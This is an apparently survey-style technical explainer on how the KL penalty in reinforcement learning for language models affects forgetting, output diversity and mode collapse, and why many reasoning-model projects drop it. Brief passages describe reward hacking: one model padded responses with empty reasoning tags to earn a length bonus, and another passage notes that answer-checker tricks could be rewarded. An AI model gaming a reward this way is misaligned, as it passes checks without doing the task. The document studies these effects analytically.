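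| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Even raising β to 2.0, a hundred times the default, did not fully restore a 1.3-billion-parameter model's scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward. Setting γ to 20 or more did restore the scores. A γ of 27.8 worked for models from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters with little loss of reward, but processing the extra text doubled the training time.

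The penalty probably failed because it acted only on customers' prompts, while the pretraining text covered a much wider range of inputs. The SFT model, the usual reference, had already lost some of these skills. Without solved examples in the prompt, the largest model's DROP score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 during SFT. But this loss is a less likely explanation, because the penalty still failed when the researchers varied β with the original GPT-3 as the reference. The coefficients are specific to GPT-3 and that reward model.

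### Why reinforcement learning may forget little anyway

More recent evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can preserve old skills without a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO with no KL penalty (β = 0). It then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all of their old scores, while the SFT models' scores fell much more.

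Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting regardless of training method. The best predictor was the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), on prompts from the new task. In a small image-classification network, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for reverse KL and 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, forward KL explained 71%. Lambert quotes the 96% figure without mentioning that it comes from the small network.

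Because the network was small, they could also work out which correct labels would require the least KL divergence from the starting model. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage seems to come from ending up close to the starting model, whatever the training method.

Reinforcement learning tends to end up close to the original model because it learns from the model's own samples. Suppose a model solves a problem 25% of the time. Reinforcing its correct answers moves it towards its original distribution conditioned on success. This is the closest distribution that always succeeds, with a KL divergence of ln 4 ≈ 1.4 nats from the original. SFT trains the model to imitate solutions from elsewhere. If one of these has a probability of e⁻⁵⁰ under the original model, a policy that always gives it is 50 nats away.

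An alternative explanation is that reinforcement learning also trains on wrong answers. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model only on its own correct answers, and it behaved much like a model trained with GRPO. Another model, trained on both right and wrong answers that it had not generated itself, behaved like one trained with SFT.

They also prove that an idealised form of policy-gradient training ends at the closest policy that always succeeds. The proof requires each update to fit the reweighted distribution almost exactly before the model draws new samples. Real training takes small steps instead, and in the earlier example of two good responses with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, small steps favour the more likely one. But even a complete collapse onto that response is only 1.6 nats from the starting policy, compared with a minimum of 1.2 for any policy that always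 succeeds.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) supports this account with a simple model of one old and one new cluster of behaviour. When the clusters are far apart, reinforcement learning with a reverse-KL objective can adjust the new one while barely disturbing the old one, but the analysis assumes a target distribution that explicitly retains the old behaviour.

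None of the language models in *RL's Razor* was trained with a KL penalty, though these results are sometimes taken as support for one. Runs with low KL forgot less, but that correlation doesn't show that holding KL down with a penalty would reduce forgetting in a run that would otherwise drift far.

### Tests on newer tasks

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies understated forgetting because they used old benchmarks that may have been in the models' pretraining data. They trained models that process both images and text on five recent tasks, one after another, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting, and GRPO's KL penalty slowed learning on the new tasks without reducing that forgetting.

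Their explanation is that forgetting depends on how far the policy has drifted on prompts from the old tasks, and the penalty measures drift on the new ones. The second is a good guide to the first only when the two sets of prompts are similar. They prove that the mean reward on an old task can change by at most

B√(K/2),

where B is the range of the reward and K is the forward KL per response on that task's prompts. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a K of 0.02 nats limits the loss to 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so the bound is no longer informative.

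An average over many benchmarks can hide this kind of damage. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL vision-language models on a single new domain. Scores on a test of counting objects in images fell by as much as 67%, but the average across all benchmarks stayed flat because science and reasoning scores rose. Every existing method they compared, including GRPO with a KL penalty, had at least one run in which a benchmark score fell by 36% or more.

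Their own method also compares the policy with the reference, but on strings of random tokens instead of training prompts. Its worst loss in the same tests was 9.1%. It also replaces KL with a different measure of distance, so the change of inputs may not explain the whole improvement. With enough random strings, the method worked about as well as it did with a curated set of real examples. But the theory in *CFA* suggests that fully protecting skills closely related to the new task still requires relevant examples.

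Kumar and colleagues found that forgetting was already small in four text-only models, which may partly explain why Shenfeld and colleagues saw so little of it in their language models. When a text-only model is trained on a narrow task, severe forgetting is a risk to test for rather than assume.

A model can also lose skills in the domain it is training on. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) measures such losses during GRPO training on tasks including mathematics and coding, and counts those the model did not later recover. Replaying successful responses during training better preserved the share of problems the model could solve within many attempts. A fixed reference does not protect abilities the model gains later in training.

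### Running the checks

Each check should compare the trained policy with the reference and, if possible, with a policy trained without the penalty (β = 0). The second comparison is needed to tell whether the penalty made a difference.

Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, is a common measure of readability. A perplexity of 10 means that the tokens were, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely options. The policy's text may be garbled if its perplexity under the reference model is much higher than that of the reference's own samples. A much lower perplexity suggests stock phrases or repetition. Because the penalty directly rewards text that is probable under the reference, measuring perplexity with a separate language model is a more independent test.

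Repetition needs its own measure because repetitive text can have low perplexity, which normally indicates fluent writing. Khalifa and colleagues measured the share of distinct words in each text, and the same calculation works for sequences of several words. Longer texts naturally repeat more, so the comparison should use responses of similar length.

Lambert also lists switching languages and excessive special characters as signs of over-optimisation. The largest InstructGPT model, fine-tuned on data that was more than 96% English, often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. Perplexity may not reveal this either, because one unlikely switch barely changes the average over a long answer. A better check is to send prompts in several languages and count the replies in the wrong language.

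Benchmarks for skills should differ substantially from the training prompts. Shah and colleagues, for example, gave science questions to models trained on mathematics. Kumar and colleagues recommend reporting the average change over the k worst-affected benchmarks, for every k from one to the full set. If one of ten benchmarks falls by 60% and the other nine each rise by 6.7%, the overall average is zero, but the figure for k = 1 is −60%. The lowest of many noisy changes will usually be negative by chance, so it helps to evaluate the reference model twice and measure how large a drop noise alone produces.

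Forward KL on prompts outside the training set is an easier warning sign to measure. The reference model generates the responses, and forward KL compares the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them. This requires no answer key, so it can cover kinds of prompts that have no benchmark. A high value shows where to test, but it doesn't prove that the policy has lost a skill, since the policy may only have changed its style.

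## Checking what the penalty does to diversity

Even with a KL penalty, a policy can stay fluent and keep its skills while giving nearly the same answer to a question every time. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, two texts made up four-fifths of the samples from the penalised policy. The unpenalised policy produced only one text, but it was trained on a different reward.

### Variety within one prompt and across prompts

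If a model writes 16 stories about a doctor and all 16 are about a Dr. Amelia and her ailing father, it lacks variety within the prompt. If its stories about doctors, sailors and thieves all have the same tone and ending, it lacks variety across prompts. A model can have one kind of variety without the other. For example, a model that gives one fixed answer to each question has no variety within a prompt, but its answers to different questions may differ a great deal.

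Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured both. For variety within a prompt, they drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, scored each set of 16, and averaged the scores. For variety across prompts, they took one response to each prompt and scored the whole collection. They used three scores:

| Score | How it works |
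|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | The share of one- to five-word sequences that do not repeat earlier ones, corrected for length |
| Sentence-BERT | A network turns each response into a vector, and the score is 1 minus the average similarity between vectors |
| NLI | A network judges pairs of sentences from different responses, and contradictions raise the score while implications lower it |

None of these scores measures quality, so random words would do well on the first. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) count only good responses. They gave models 108 open-ended programming prompts and ran each resulting program on test inputs. Their basic measure is the number of distinct behaviors among the programs that run without errors, divided by the total number of programs sampled.

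Two models can rank differently depending on whether we compare the variety among their working programs or the number of distinct working programs they produce. For example, a base model might write 20 working programs in 100 attempts, all different, while a tuned model writes 90 that fall into 30 kinds. The tuned model's working programs are less varied, but it gives the user more distinct ones. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in released Llama and Tulu models, where preference-tuned models varied less among their valid programs than base and SFT models but wrote enough additional valid programs to produce more distinct ones overall.

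Counting distinct good responses is therefore the right measure for someone who needs many usable ideas. Comparing variety among the good responses only is a better way to check whether training narrowed the model. The released models differ in much more than their KL penalty, so we can't tell from this study what the penalty contributed.

### Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-n

Kirk and colleagues ran the first careful comparison of the training stages. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, then either trained it further with PPO at β = 0.05 or used the reward model to pick the best of 16 samples. They repeated the comparison with five sizes of another model, OPT, using the best of 64 samples. These are the scores for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters:

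| Score | Within a prompt: SFT | Within a prompt: RLHF | Across prompts: SFT | Across prompts: RLHF | Across prompts: best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| NLI | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Sixteen copies of one summary would score about 1/16, or 0.06, for distinct n-grams. The RLHF model scored 0.07, so it wrote almost the same summary every time, despite a KL penalty of ordinary strength.

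LLaMA also lost much of its variety within prompts on the first two scores, though not on NLI. Its loss across prompts was small. Best-of-16 kept about as much variety across prompts as SFT on the first two scores, so selecting with a reward model does not by itself explain that loss. Among the OPT models, RLHF reduced variety across prompts most at 125 million parameters, and the table shows no loss at 6.7 billion.

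The researchers saw no meaningful differences when they used the same scores to compare models that follow general instructions. They suspect that the scores, which suit short texts, missed differences between the models. RLHF models also tend to write longer answers, which complicates the comparison.

#### A stronger penalty with less variety

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on the summarisation task with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Higher values gave less variety, and generally worse summaries too. If the penalty preserved variety, raising β should have preserved more of it.

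The policies trained with a strong penalty must have ended up far from their target distributions to produce this result. At β = 1, the target should be nearly as varied as the SFT model, because a 1-point advantage in score multiplies one summary's probability relative to another's by only 2.7.

Kirk and colleagues do not say why. One possibility is that training amplified noise. Their program rescaled the training signal in each batch to a standard size. When a strong penalty leaves little reward to gain, rescaling magnifies random differences between samples, and training then reinforces whichever responses happened to score higher. Over many batches, this can narrow the range of a policy's responses even if none is better than the others. This is a guess, and nobody has tested it on these models.

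A newer experiment found an effect in the opposite direction. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as a collectivist and an individualist one, and always rewarded the same side. Because each question had only two permitted answers, their RLHF program could compute the expected reward and the KL divergence exactly, without sampling noise. With a weaker penalty, the rewarded side became more dominant.

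The models also became harder to steer. Even when prompted to take the other side, they increasingly gave the rewarded answer, and mostly could no longer identify which answer matched the instruction. A weaker penalty made this worse at the same number of training steps, both in RLHF with Llama-3.1 and in DPO with GPT-4.1 mini. Extra fine-tuning only on matching answers to views restored much of the lost ability and left the default answers mostly unchanged.

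Dierking and colleagues tracked which of two views a model favours, while Kirk and colleagues tracked the variety of free text. Despite this difference, the contrast between their results suggests that a stronger penalty protects variety when training follows the objective accurately, and that ordinary PPO may not follow it accurately enough.

### Nonzero probability is not variety

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the penalty prevents collapse. The target multiplies each reference probability by a positive number, so if the reference gives every response a nonzero probability, the target does too. The paper concludes that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution."

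The mathematics is correct, but the guarantee is very weak. A policy that gives one answer 99.9999% of the time and another 0.0001% of the time assigns both a nonzero probability, yet only about one in 60,000 sets of 16 responses from it would contain both answers.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows how ordinary settings lead to these figures. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference gives the two equal probability. The target raises the 4-to-1 preference odds to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the policy gives A 80% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, so the policy almost never gives B, the answer a fifth of people prefer.

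With no KL penalty, the optimal policy would give answer A every time, so it is a little misleading for Slocum and colleagues to attribute the loss of diversity to the penalty. Their analysis shows that a single coefficient, β, controls the two terms that Jaques and colleagues had separated, the cross-entropy term for realistic text and the entropy term for variety. A designer who lowers β to let the policy leave the reference therefore also gives up most of the reward for variety.

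#### Separate coefficients for realism and variety

Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives each term its own coefficient:

E[r(y)] + α H(π) + β E[log π_ref(y)].

Setting α = β restores the usual objective. Otherwise, we can put everything inside one logarithm, as in the derivation of the ordinary target, and get

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α).

This is the ordinary target raised to the power β/α and rescaled to sum to 1. The ratio α/β therefore acts as a temperature for whole responses. Ordinary temperature flattens the distribution for each token separately, so a long response has hundreds of chances to go wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a DPO model at an ordinary temperature of 1.4 began a story about a doctor and ended it in fragments of computer code.

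But a higher α also weakens the reference's influence on the target. β is 0.1 throughout the table. The third column shows the share of answer A in the 80/20 example. For two responses with equal rewards, one of which is a million times as likely as the other under the reference, the last column shows how many times as likely it is under the target.

| α | α/β | Share of the majority answer | Remaining advantage of the likelier response |
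|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 99.9999% | 1,000,000 times |
| 0.2 | 2 | 99.9% | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 5 | 94% | 16 times |
| 1 | 10 | 80% | 4 times |

When the policy represents people's preferences in proportion, the reference has almost no power to exclude odd text, so only the reward model can exclude it. Slocum and colleagues found that settings between the first and last rows worked best. At α/β = 2, the ratio in their example stories, the target still gives the majority answer 99.9% of the time, so in practice they gained more varied writing but not proportional representation.

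They tested a DPO version of the method on Mistral 7B models. For chat, they paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. The method gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine pairings, and it also beat more refined sampling methods in six.

On mathematics problems, the benefit depended on difficulty. Plain DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where a model's most likely approach usually works. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts each, the new method beat plain DPO by 10% and DPO with a higher temperature by 4%. It needed 84 attempts to match plain DPO's result with 128. On multiple-choice tests, the probabilities from models trained with the new method also matched their accuracy more closely. These results come from DPO, so they support the analysis of the objective but do not show how separate coefficients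 would behave in PPO.

Sharpening a majority view is sometimes reasonable. In the chat dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagree on 37% of comparisons, and the researchers note that much of this disagreement is probably random error. If so, a policy that strongly favours the majority answer is averaging out those errors. However, a reward model's score does not show whether a 60% preference reflects different tastes or careless rating.

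### Small reward gaps and equal rewards

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find two common situations where even perfect training would not give varied responses.

In the first case, good responses have slightly different rewards. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by just 0.01. At β = 0.001, a value some projects use for reasoning models, the target distribution makes the higher-reward response e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. The paper's example, a gap of 0.1, gives a factor of 2.6 × 10⁴³, and no reward model is accurate enough to justify such a preference.

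In the second case, good responses have equal rewards, for example because a program gives 1 for every correct answer. The target then keeps these responses in the same ratio as the reference at every β. If the reference uses one method of proof a thousand times as often as another, so does the target. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely, but it doesn't make rare correct answers more common relative to other correct answers.

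If the rarer response has the higher reward, β decides which response wins. The two are equally likely in the target when

β = (R₂ − R₁) / (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)).

In the paper's example, one response has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and a rarer one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. They are equally likely at β = 0.132. At β = 0.15, the common response is 1.3 times as likely as the rare one. At 0.1, the rare one is 1.8 times as likely, and at 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. Both responses keep a substantial probability only within a narrow range of β, and that range differs from pair to pair.

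#### When training goes further than the target

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the case of equal rewards on Qwen2.5-3B. They asked the model to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one run with the ordinary penalty ended up giving only one of the two answers. Most settled on 1, which the original model already preferred.

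This only partly supports their claim that the objective itself causes collapse. The target keeps 1 and 2 in the original model's ratio. A run that settled on 2 therefore moved away from the target, and a run that settled entirely on 1 overshot it, unless the original model almost never said 2. So the objective explains why training doesn't correct an imbalance, but something in the training process must have made the imbalance grow.

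#### Forward KL as a remedy

GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a flexible policy can match a target distribution with two peaks using either reverse or forward KL, so variety depends mostly on whether the target has two peaks. People often attribute collapse to the direction of the divergence instead. Reverse KL is supposedly "mode-seeking", settling on one cluster of good responses, while forward KL is "mass-covering" and spreads over all of them. That explanation holds when the policy is too simple to match its target. For example, a single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks will sit on one peak under reverse KL and stretch across both under forward KL.

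Penalising forward KL changes the target, as Tang and Munos pointed out in their work on GRPO's penalty, but it does not guarantee a varied one. With equal rewards, the new target keeps the reference's ratio, as the usual one does. With unequal rewards, it favours the better response less strongly. For two equally likely responses with a reward gap of 0.01, at β = 0.001, the better one becomes about 20 times as likely as the other under the forward-KL target, compared with 22,000 times under the usual one. The worse response keeps about 5% of the probability, which is an improvement but far from an even split. In the random-number task, policies with a forward-KL penalty also produced less varied answers than the researchers' own method did.

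Changing the divergence can still help in practice. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimate their divergence on samples from the initial policy. They report higher accuracy on mathematics and database queries, both for single attempts and for the best of several, and less forgetting on other tasks.

The source of the samples may matter as much as the formula. A penalty estimated on the policy's own responses rarely accounts for a solution that the policy has almost stopped using. The initial policy still writes that solution, so using its samples keeps the solution in training. This would help the policy stay near its target, but it would not make the target more varied.

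#### Adjusting the reward to equalise good responses

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the target through the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good response. In each batch it picks an anchor z, the good response that the reference finds most likely. Every good response y then receives the reward

R(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)],

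while the others keep their original rewards. The bonus for a rare response exactly cancels its disadvantage under the reference, so the target gives all good responses the same probability.

Suppose two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 and a reward of 1 each. At β = 0.1, the rarer answer's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × ln 9 = 1.22. This makes the two answers equally likely under the new target, whereas the first is nine times as likely as the second under the ordinary one.

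In the random-number task, many runs with MARA gave 1 and 2 about equally often, with no loss of correct formatting. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat requests. The table compares MARA with two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO. A separate reward model supplied the quality score, and the last column counts clearly different kinds of answer:

| Model | Quality | Distinct n-grams | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
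|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for quality and 0.25 for distinct answers, so the reverse-KL version's advantage over RLOO in distinct answers could be due to chance. The forward-KL version more clearly outperformed RLOO. No trained model was as semantically diverse as the original model. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than a standard method, but broader measures of chemical variety hardly changed.

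The adjustment also removes a safeguard, because above the threshold the reference no longer makes ordinary text more likely than strange text. If a program checks only the final answer, a clear solution and a page of nonsense that ends with the right number both pass, and the target makes them equally likely. A response that uses a rare trick to fool the checker also becomes as likely as the clear solution. MARA is therefore safest where passing the threshold reliably means that a response is good.

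### Other causes of collapse

In several of these experiments, policies became narrower than their targets, so the penalised objective cannot fully explain the narrowing. Other possible causes lie in the training process, the data or the earlier stages.

#### Rewarding what the policy already does

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward. Gradient ascent reinforces common answers faster than rare ones, which is why the more likely of two equally good responses became even more likely in the earlier example.

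Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable but do not say how fast it happens. In that example, two correct answers start at 20% and 10%, and wrong answers make up the rest. In a numerical solution, the ratio between the two correct answers rises from 2 to about 5 by the time the policy is right 90% of the time, and to about 14 at 99%. Most of the narrowing therefore comes with the last few percentage points of accuracy. The collapse slows as errors disappear, because a correct answer's advantage over the average shrinks.

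They also argue that a KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure" and needs careful tuning. In the example, a small β restores the original ratio so slowly that a run may stop long before the ratio recovers.

One correction to GRPO divides each answer's reward by its frequency among the current samples. Suppose every correct answer starts with a reward of 1. If six of eight samples give one correct answer and two give another, the reward becomes 1/0.75 = 1.33 for the first answer and 1/0.25 = 4 for the second. In a simple grid world with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one region despite an entropy bonus, while the corrected version found all four. The method requires a way to tell whether two responses count as the same answer, which is easy in a grid world but hard for essays.

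#### Training for too long

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that much of the loss of diversity happens late in training. They use Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k if each attempt succeeds with probability p. At p = 1/8, Pass@256 is already effectively 1, so further training on that problem can't meaningfully raise it.

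In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes over a set of math problems, with eight attempts per problem in each pass. Between the 5th and the 20th pass, average accuracy on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, 64% of the training effort went to problems the model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts.

When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, Pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. One success in eight is weaker evidence than they suggest, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will occasionally succeed within eight attempts, yet its Pass@256 on that problem is only 92%. But the main result does not depend on this.

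The target distribution could not have caused the fall in Pass@256. When correct answers get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, the target raises the chance of success on every problem the reference model can sometimes solve, so Pass@k should rise for every k. The loss must come from how training approaches the target or how its effects spread to new problems. Whatever the value of β, stopping at the 5th pass would have avoided most of the loss while barely reducing accuracy.

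#### Labelers who prefer familiar text

Human preferences may themselves favour the typical. Suppose that, between two equally good responses, labelers lean slightly towards the one that reads more like ordinary text, so that the reward model learns a reward of

r(y) = quality(y) + c log π_ref(y).

The target is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(1 + c/β) exp(quality(y)/β). The bias sharpens the reference distribution, and a small β makes the sharpening worse.

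If c = 0.05 and one summary is 22,000 times as likely under the reference as an equally good one, labelers would choose the more likely summary 62% of the time, a bias that is easy to overlook. At β = 0.05, the exponent is 2, so that summary is 485 million times as likely as the other under the target. A stronger penalty would reduce the effect of the bias, but only better preference data or a corrected reward would remove it.

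#### Variety lost before reinforcement learning

If supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has already made the reference model's outputs less diverse, the penalty keeps the policy close to that narrower distribution and makes it harder for the policy to regain diversity. Kirk and colleagues used the SFT model as their baseline, so their comparison does not measure diversity lost during SFT.

Dierking and colleagues show how quickly supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model. When every training example took the same side, their models chose that side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass over the data. They made their examples one-sided by design, and ordinary fine-tuning data is more mixed. In GX-Chen and colleagues' chat experiment, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers only from 4.01 to 3.96, so measuring only the diversity lost during reinforcement learning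 can miss most of what a model has lost since pretraining. A full check should also sample from the pretrained model, using a prompt that shows the task format.

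## Deciding whether to keep, drop or replace the penalty

Most recent recipes for training reasoning models on problems with checkable answers leave out the KL penalty. The projects give several reasons, but few tested removing the penalty separately from other changes, and in some projects training broke down without it.

### What projects have done since 2025

*DAPO* (2025) describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from near 0% to 50% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. The system omits the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point, so keeping it close is unnecessary. The paper adds its techniques to a GRPO baseline one at a time, raising the score from 30% to 50%, but no step isolates the effect of removing the penalty.

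Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested removing the penalty in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with and without KL terms in the loss and in the reward, and the version with neither was the most stable and scored highest. They add that the term slows training, uses compute and needs tuning. Their main runs made only one policy update per batch, so clipping had no effect and nothing in the objective kept the policy close to an earlier version. Large batches, with 64 responses to each of 128 prompts, and a low learning rate probably kept training stable. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, one standard test of general knowledge, rose from 83.3% to 84.9%.

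The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a case where the penalty held back training. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0.001, then continued from that checkpoint with either the same β or no penalty, keeping the original model as the reference. With the penalty, KL fell rapidly towards zero, which means the model was moving back towards the original, and accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving. A newer reference might have prevented this, so the result is stronger evidence against an outdated reference than against penalties in general.

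*MiMo* (2025), on Xiaomi's reasoning model, and *Olmo 3* (2025) give similar reasons for dropping the KL penalty: the policy can change more freely, and training stays stable. *Olmo 3* adds that removing it did not cause overoptimisation, and cites GLM-4.5 as a precedent. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. The earlier Kimi k1.5 did have a reference, which is a recent version of the policy rather than one fixed model in the derivation Jiaqi (2025) works through in *Kimi K1.5 Technical Report*. ProRL, an NVIDIA project on long training runs, kept a penalty and periodically reset its reference.

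The largest recent exception is *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. Its first stage penalises KL from a frozen reference to stabilise training. It also loosens clipping so tokens outside the usual interval still contribute to the gradient, which may increase the need for some other restraint.

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty, and that a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. At that β, the penalty for 100 nats of drift is 0.01 points of reward, which barely constrains the target distribution. The penalty probably helped by steadying the updates.

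### Why a checked answer changes the case

A program that checks answers usually makes fewer errors than a learned reward model, so the policy has fewer errors to exploit and there is less need for the penalty. To keep errors rare, DAPO's developers rewrote problems so that every answer is an integer, which is easy to parse, and Hu and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions and proofs because their checker could not grade them reliably. Extra reward terms can reintroduce errors. When the visual-spatial team added a bonus for length, the model learned to earn it by adding more reasoning and answer tags that contained no useful thinking.

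The policy also has to move further from the reference model. A base model rarely writes out step-by-step derivations, and a policy that learns to do so will write much longer responses, which increases the total penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, notes that a KL term can significantly limit how much responses lengthen. But it lists two projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the term and whose models still improved substantially.

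Computing the KL penalty requires running a second model, the reference, throughout training, because the policy keeps generating new responses to score. At 16 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter reference takes 14 gigabytes of memory and a trillion-parameter one takes 2 terabytes. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference did not both fit on two H100 GPUs. That is a good practical reason, but it isn't evidence about whether the penalty would have helped.

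Dropping the KL penalty has a drawback even when the checker is perfect. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective at β = 0 makes no reference to the base model. Every policy that always passes the check therefore scores equally well, including one that has forgotten everything else. How much the model retains depends on the training process, which often preserves old skills but isn't guaranteed to.

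### Raising β when the checker is right

A model can also learn habits that work on the training problems but fail on new ones, however accurate the checker is. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked, after 140 steps. Further training raised the training reward but lowered accuracy on the test. They then restarted from the peak with different values of β, using the peak checkpoint as the reference. (With the original base model as the reference, accuracy fell quickly.)

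Values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. At β = 1.0 the decline stopped, but so did the improvement.

The penalty restrains useful changes as well as harmful ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the KL divergence into changes in the share of wrong answers, the mix of right answers and the mix of wrong answers. Suppose the reference is right half the time. The change in share alone then contributes 0.193 nats whether the new policy is right 80% of the time or 20%, so a large β penalizes both changes equally.

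Huang and colleagues also measured KL in both directions. Raising β sharply reduced reverse KL, but forward KL fell much more slowly, a sign that the policy was still abandoning some of the reference's solutions. They blame the reverse KL penalty, which penalizes a policy only slightly for dropping a solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because their main runs used K3 in the loss, which has the gradient of forward KL, and K2 gave similar results. A simpler explanation is that K2 and K3 are both computed from the policy's own samples, which rarely contain the solutions it is abandoning.

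Their alternative puts those solutions back into the samples. For each problem, one response in the group comes from the reference model, and the program keeps it only if it is correct. This "anchor" then counts as a successful response in the usual update. In a group of 16 where 5 of the policy's own 15 responses are correct, the anchor's advantage is 1.29 standard deviations. If 14 are correct, it is 0.26, so the anchor has less influence on problems that the policy already solves reliably.

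ARMOR also changes the clipping rule by applying it to a mixture of the policy and the reference. Suppose the policy has a weight of 0.8 in the mixture, ε is the usual 0.2, and a token has a probability of 1% under the recent policy and 50% under the reference. Ordinary clipping stops rewarding increases in the token's probability beyond 1.2%, while the mixed version rewards them up to 3.7%. The policy can therefore more quickly recover correct steps that the reference favours.

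The table shows accuracy at the best checkpoint before and after the extra training. QAE is another reinforcement learning method.

| Model and original method | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | GPQA science, before | GPQA science, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6% | 45.8% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 45.6% | 54.3% | 49.9% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1% | 44.8% | 40.8% | 39.0% |

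Anchors alone stopped the decline. The mixture alone raised peak accuracy on AIME 2024 from 37% to above 40%, but accuracy later fell. The researchers chose checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, which are part of the mathematics average, so that average is somewhat inflated. Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO also gained 2.9 and 6.7 points on the other two mathematics tests. The method is hard to apply to chat because it needs extra sampling from the reference and a reliable way to recognise correct answers.

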